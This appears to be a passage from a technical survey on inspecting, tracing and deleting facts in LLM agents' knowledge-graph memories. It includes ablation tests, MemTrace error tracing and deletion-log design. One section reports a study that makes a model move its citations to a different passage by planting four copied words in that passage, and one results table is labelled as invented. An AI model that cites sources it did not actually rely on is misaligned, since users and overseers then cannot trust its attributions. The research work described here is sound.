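Kim and colleagues write that a knowledge graph makes it "easy to see what the agents remember and forget", which is plausible for their agent with 48 records. The merged graph of Rusu and colleagues had 46,538 edges, and checking each for five seconds would take about 65 hours. A person inspecting a graph that large has to search it instead, and a search that starts from the sister's node misses the Porto edge, just as the assistant's search did.

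Relation labels can be too vague to interpret. The triple (Ana, associated with, Lyon) could mean that Ana lives in Lyon, works there or once visited. Vague labels are tempting because they are seldom wrong. Belova and colleagues accepted only "associated with" as a relation between obesity and diabetes.

Summaries are harder to trace than single facts. Zep links a community summary to the entities it covers, but it doesn't link each sentence in the summary to a message. If the summary covers 30 entities, a person who doubts one sentence may have to check the facts about all 30.

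Other decisions are recorded only as numbers. If a program merged two nodes because their similarity was 0.93 and its threshold was 0.92, a person can see that the score was high enough, but not what made the two descriptions similar.

The model also uses knowledge that was never in the graph. Answering whether Ana still lives in France requires the fact that Porto is in Portugal. No message mentions this fact, so it probably comes from the model's parameters, and a person who reads only the graph won't notice if the model gets it wrong.

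A record can also be readable but false. For example, the record (Ana from accounting, lives in, Porto) has a clear label, an exact date and a genuine source. The user would spot the error at once, but a developer who knows neither woman probably wouldn't.

### A cited record may not be the cause

An answer can cite a record that had no part in producing it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the assumption that the cited record produced the answer as critical and unverified. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that can name the capital of Germany without retrieval. It answers Berlin, then cites a retrieved document that gives the same answer. The citation is correct, but the document had no effect on the answer.

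Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model can be made to change its citations. A 7-billion-parameter model answered questions from five retrieved passages and cited one passage after each sentence. The researchers then copied four words from a sentence of the answer into a passage that the model hadn't cited for it, left the supporting passage in place, and asked the question again. In one case, the model first cited an article about Heath Ledger for the statement that he played the Joker. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman television episode.

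The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a fourth set based on web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better overall.

The test shows that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage. It doesn't directly show which passage produced the original answer, and a larger model might be harder to mislead. A model also can't know from its training where a user's sister lives, so it is less likely to answer from its parameters and add a citation afterwards. But an edge, a summary and a message may all place Ana in Lyon, and the model may cite one of them but rely on another. An answer can also be wrong even when its citation identifies the real cause, since the wrong answers in MemDoctor nearly always quoted the corrupted record.

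### Removing a triple and asking again

A more direct test is to change the graph and repeat the question. A developer could try several edits on a copy of the graph from just before the October answer. The results below are invented.

| Edit to the copy | Answer | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| None, asked five times | Lyon every time | the answer doesn't vary by chance |
| Hide the sister's Lyon edge | Lyon | other records, such as her summary or her job, also point to Lyon |
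| Hide everything that connects her to Lyon | I don't know | the model relied on at least one of these records |
| Hide the colleague's Porto edge | Lyon | very little, because the search never returned this edge |
| Move the Porto edge to the sister, close the Lyon edge and rebuild her summary | Porto | attaching the message to the wrong woman caused the error |

Two studies have removed parts of a knowledge graph in this way, but both used graphs built from documents, not an agent's memory. Balanos and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, many of them from medical entrance exams, and a graph of 53,411 nodes and 133,287 edges. Their program finds the shortest path between the entities in a question, then removes one node, edge or triple at a time. In one set of 128 questions, removing triples had the most effect in 57, removing nodes in 41 and removing edges in 30. In the other set,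 of 37 questions, the counts were 23 for triples, 6 for nodes and 8 for edges. These counts don't measure how often a removal changed the answer.

Their worked example shows that the most influential node can be one that misleads the model. The question asks how to classify the condition of a baby whose lungs are underdeveloped because missing kidneys led to a shortage of amniotic fluid. The system chose "an association". When the program removed the node in the middle of the path, the answer changed to "a sequence", which is the correct medical term. The node had misled the model, yet the system presents it to the user as the most important condition for answering.

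Removing only the label of the path's last edge also changed the answer to "a sequence", but removing the whole last triple left it at "an association". Oddly, removing more information had less effect. This may be due to chance, or the broken wording of a path with a missing label may have affected the answer.

Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026), in *XGRAG*, measured the effect on free-text answers about stories and trivia. If a₀ is the original answer and aₚ the answer after removing a node or edge p, the importance of p is

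Imp(p) = 1 − sim(a₀, aₚ)

where sim is the cosine similarity of the two answers' embeddings. The program then divides every score by the highest one. The top component therefore gets a score of 1 even if removing it barely changed the answer. The measure would also suit an agent's memory poorly, because "She lives in Lyon" and "She lives in Porto" are similar sentences, so a complete reversal of the fact could get a low score.

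Removing nodes from the graph identified relevant components with an F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.54 for removing words from text. But Li and colleagues defined a component as relevant if its text resembled the answer, so the result shows that two automatic measures agree fairly well, not that either finds what caused the answer. On one story, the score fell from 0.71 to 0.41 when the program didn't first merge duplicate entities.

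These tests need a model call for every component. Testing an answer based on 20 edges takes 20 calls, and testing every pair, to find edges that can replace each other, takes another 190. Balanos and colleagues averaged about 20 calls per question by testing only the path, while a method that removed five tokens of text at a time needed more than 60.

Similar tests exist for agents' memories, though not for triples. *ConMem* (2026) describes a system that answers a question with and without a memory. A model judges which answer is better without being told which one used the memory, and a separate check tests whether the memory changed the response. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds a third condition with an altered memory, which can help separate the effect of the memory's content from the effect of extra text.

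Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, explain why removing a record from the store can give a misleading result. The effect of a memory m on the answer to a question is

U(m) = P(m is retrieved) × U_R(m)

where U_R(m) is the difference m makes once the model reads it. If the search never returns m, removing it has no effect, however useful it would have been. This is the situation of the colleague's Porto edge, which contains the right city. In their experiments, 52.2% of changes to the store left the retrieved text exactly as it was.

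Their remedy reserves a few places in the model's input for randomly chosen memories. With this change, a needed memory scored higher than an unneeded one 66% of the time, up from 54%, where 50% is chance. The scores still couldn't predict which memories would help with new questions, so they are better suited to explaining an old answer than to choosing what to delete.

### MemTrace

Removing records can show what an answer depended on, but not which earlier step put a wrong record there. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces errors through the memory system's operations, which it records in a graph separate from any memory graph. Some nodes represent data, such as a message, a stored memory or a prompt, and others represent operations, such as a search or a model call. Edges connect each operation to its inputs and outputs. When an update changes a memory, the graph keeps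 the old and new versions as separate nodes.

Such a graph could supply the record of matching decisions needed to fully repair the September error. But developers have to add tracing statements to the system's code, so the graph contains only the operations they chose to trace.

Deng and colleagues distinguish seven types of error.

| Type | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Annotation | the benchmark's answer is wrong, or its evidence doesn't support it |
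| Judge | the LLM judge rejected an acceptable answer |
| Extraction | the needed information never entered the memory |
| Update | a later change removed or damaged it |
| Deletion | the system removed the memory that contained it |
| Retrieval | the memory contained it, but the search didn't return it |
| Response | the model received it and still answered wrongly |

None of these clearly fits a fact attached to the wrong person. The Porto fact was in the memory, and the search missed it only because an earlier step had attached it to the colleague's node.

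The aim is to find the decisive error, the earliest faulty operation whose correction would fix the answer if every later operation then worked perfectly. Deng and colleagues don't rerun the system to test this, because replaying a long history for each suspect would take too much computation. Instead, a language model investigates in four steps:

1. It searches the original messages, using the question and the correct answer together, and keeps up to eight.
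2. It takes the earliest item on its list and inspects the operations that used or produced it.
3. If those operations worked correctly, it adds their relevant outputs to the list.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until it finds the decisive error or reaches 200 rounds.

The correct October answer contains "Porto", so the first search would probably return the September message. The model could then follow that message to the matching step.

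Deng and colleagues tested the method on 160 failures, 40 from each of four systems, none of which was a knowledge-graph memory. One system kept the conversation in the context window, one retrieved stored text, and the other two were Mem0 without its graph and EverMemOS. The table gives the percentage of failures in which the investigating model identified the right type of error and the exact operation.

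| How the model investigates | Type, GPT-4.1 mini | Operation, GPT-4.1 mini | Type, GPT-5.4 | Operation, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the end of the log in one go | 31.9 | 13.1 | 51.9 | 18.8 |
| Searches the log for words | 20.0 | 9.4 | 53.8 | 46.3 |
| Follows the graph | 36.5 | 14.2 | 54.4 | 38.1 |

The memory systems ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and when the same model was used to investigate failures, it found the faulty operation in only one in seven. The stronger GPT-5.4 did much better but still missed most of the faulty operations, and it did best when it searched the log for words. Following the graph worked better than the word search on Mem0, where errors more often arise while the system is building or updating its memory, and found the right operation in 59% of failures compared with 55%. Following the graph with GPT-5.4 took an average of about 1.9 million tokens and four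 minutes per failure.

The method also depends on the correct answer, which a working assistant doesn't have. The first search found 70% of the messages containing the evidence when given the correct answer, 60% when given only the question, and 62% when given the question and the system's wrong answer. Someone also has to notice that the answer is wrong before an investigation can begin.

Even an imperfect diagnosis can be useful. Deng and colleagues used the results to rewrite Mem0's prompts, and its score on LoCoMo rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. Rewriting the prompts without a diagnosis lowered the score to 44.7%, but this is a weak baseline because the model was given only the final answering step and had to change all three prompts. The benchmark contains no deletion errors, so it doesn't show whether the method can find them.

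### People as inspectors

No published study appears to have measured how well people find or correct errors in an agent's memory graph. The nearest evidence comes from Deng and colleagues, five of whom labelled the failures in their benchmark by hand. The operation graphs averaged 2,263 nodes and 3,614 edges, so the interface showed only part of a graph at a time. In the first round, the rate of disagreement between two annotators ranged from 3% to 46%. The annotators were specialists who knew the systems well, and they were inspecting operations rather than facts about their own lives.

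*MemLens* (2026) presents an interface in which users can explore how an assistant values, stores and uses its memories. The demonstration uses more than 2,000 conversations with a simulated student, so it doesn't test whether real students could find a mistake. Existing benchmarks don't test this either. Nguyen and colleagues point out that most of them check the final answer, not whether the graph is correct. A useful experiment would be to plant errors in a graph of each participant's own conversations and in a plain-text version of the same facts, then compare how many errors participants find in each.

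### Deleting a fact when someone asks

Suppose the user asks the assistant to forget where Ana worked. The fact may be in many places.

| Place | What it contains | What the program has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Episode | the message of 3 March | delete it, or rewrite it without the job |
| Triples | (Ana, works at, hospital) and (hospital, is in, Lyon) | delete the job, and the hospital if nothing else needs it |
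| Embeddings | numbers computed from the message, the facts and the hospital's name | delete them, and recompute any for rewritten text |
| Summaries | Ana's summary and any group summary that mentions her job | rebuild them from the remaining facts |
| Logs | prompts and answers that repeat the fact | delete or edit the entries |
| Backups | older copies of everything above | let them expire, and repeat the deletion after any restoration |

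The episode is difficult to handle because the March message also contains Ana's relationship to the user and her move to Lyon. Deleting the message removes the source of those facts, which the user wants to keep. Rewriting it preserves them, but the stored text is then no longer what the user wrote, so an inspector needs a note that someone has changed it.

Provenance links help the program find these places only if the links are complete and the program attached each record to the right person. If the user instead asks the assistant to forget everything about her sister, a program that follows the sister's edges will miss the Porto record, which is attached to the colleague's node.

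Some systems deliberately keep records they appear to remove. *EvoGraph-Mem* (2026) describes one that excludes archived nodes from future searches but keeps them so that developers can trace corrections. Kumiho, described by Nguyen and colleagues, keeps every revision permanently and returns deprecated ones only on explicit request. The retained records are useful for an audit, but archiving or deprecating a record does not fulfil a request to delete it.

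*Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) argues that deleting content must still have an effect after a system has turned it into a skill or trained a model on it. Editing the graph can't remove a fact from a model's parameters, so a developer who trains a model on users' memories may be unable to honour a later deletion request without retraining.

### What a deletion log should keep

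Automatic forgetting can destroy evidence an audit needs. Once the penicillin node is gone, an inspector can't tell from the graph alone whether the user never mentioned the rash, the model failed to extract it, or the program deleted it. If the system kept the original messages, they would show whether the user mentioned the rash, but the inspector would still need a deletion log like the one in MaRS to tell a missed extraction from a deletion.

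The log can retain what the user wanted removed. In Deng and colleagues' example of tracing Mem0, the code that records a deletion also saves a snapshot of the deleted memory, which helps a developer understand the deletion but leaves the content in the trace. The traces contain more than a million tokens for each system tested and include the prompts, so one fact can appear many times. Deng and colleagues warn that traces from real systems may contain sensitive information, and they recommend informed consent, access control, secure storage and, where possible, anonymisation.

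Replacing a deleted fact with its hash in the log offers little protection if the fact is short and predictable. Anyone with the log could hash guesses such as "Ana works at a hospital" and "Ana works at a school" until one matched. Recording a random identifier for the fact, with the date and reason for the deletion, reveals much less and lets the program repeat the deletion after restoring a backup.

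Developers can treat the two kinds of deletion differently. When a program prunes a record for lack of use, it can keep the content in a restricted archive for a fixed period so that an inspector can still investigate recent answers. When a user asks for a deletion, the program should keep only the random identifier, date and reason. An inspector examining an answer based on that record will see that a record is missing but can't reconstruct what the model read.
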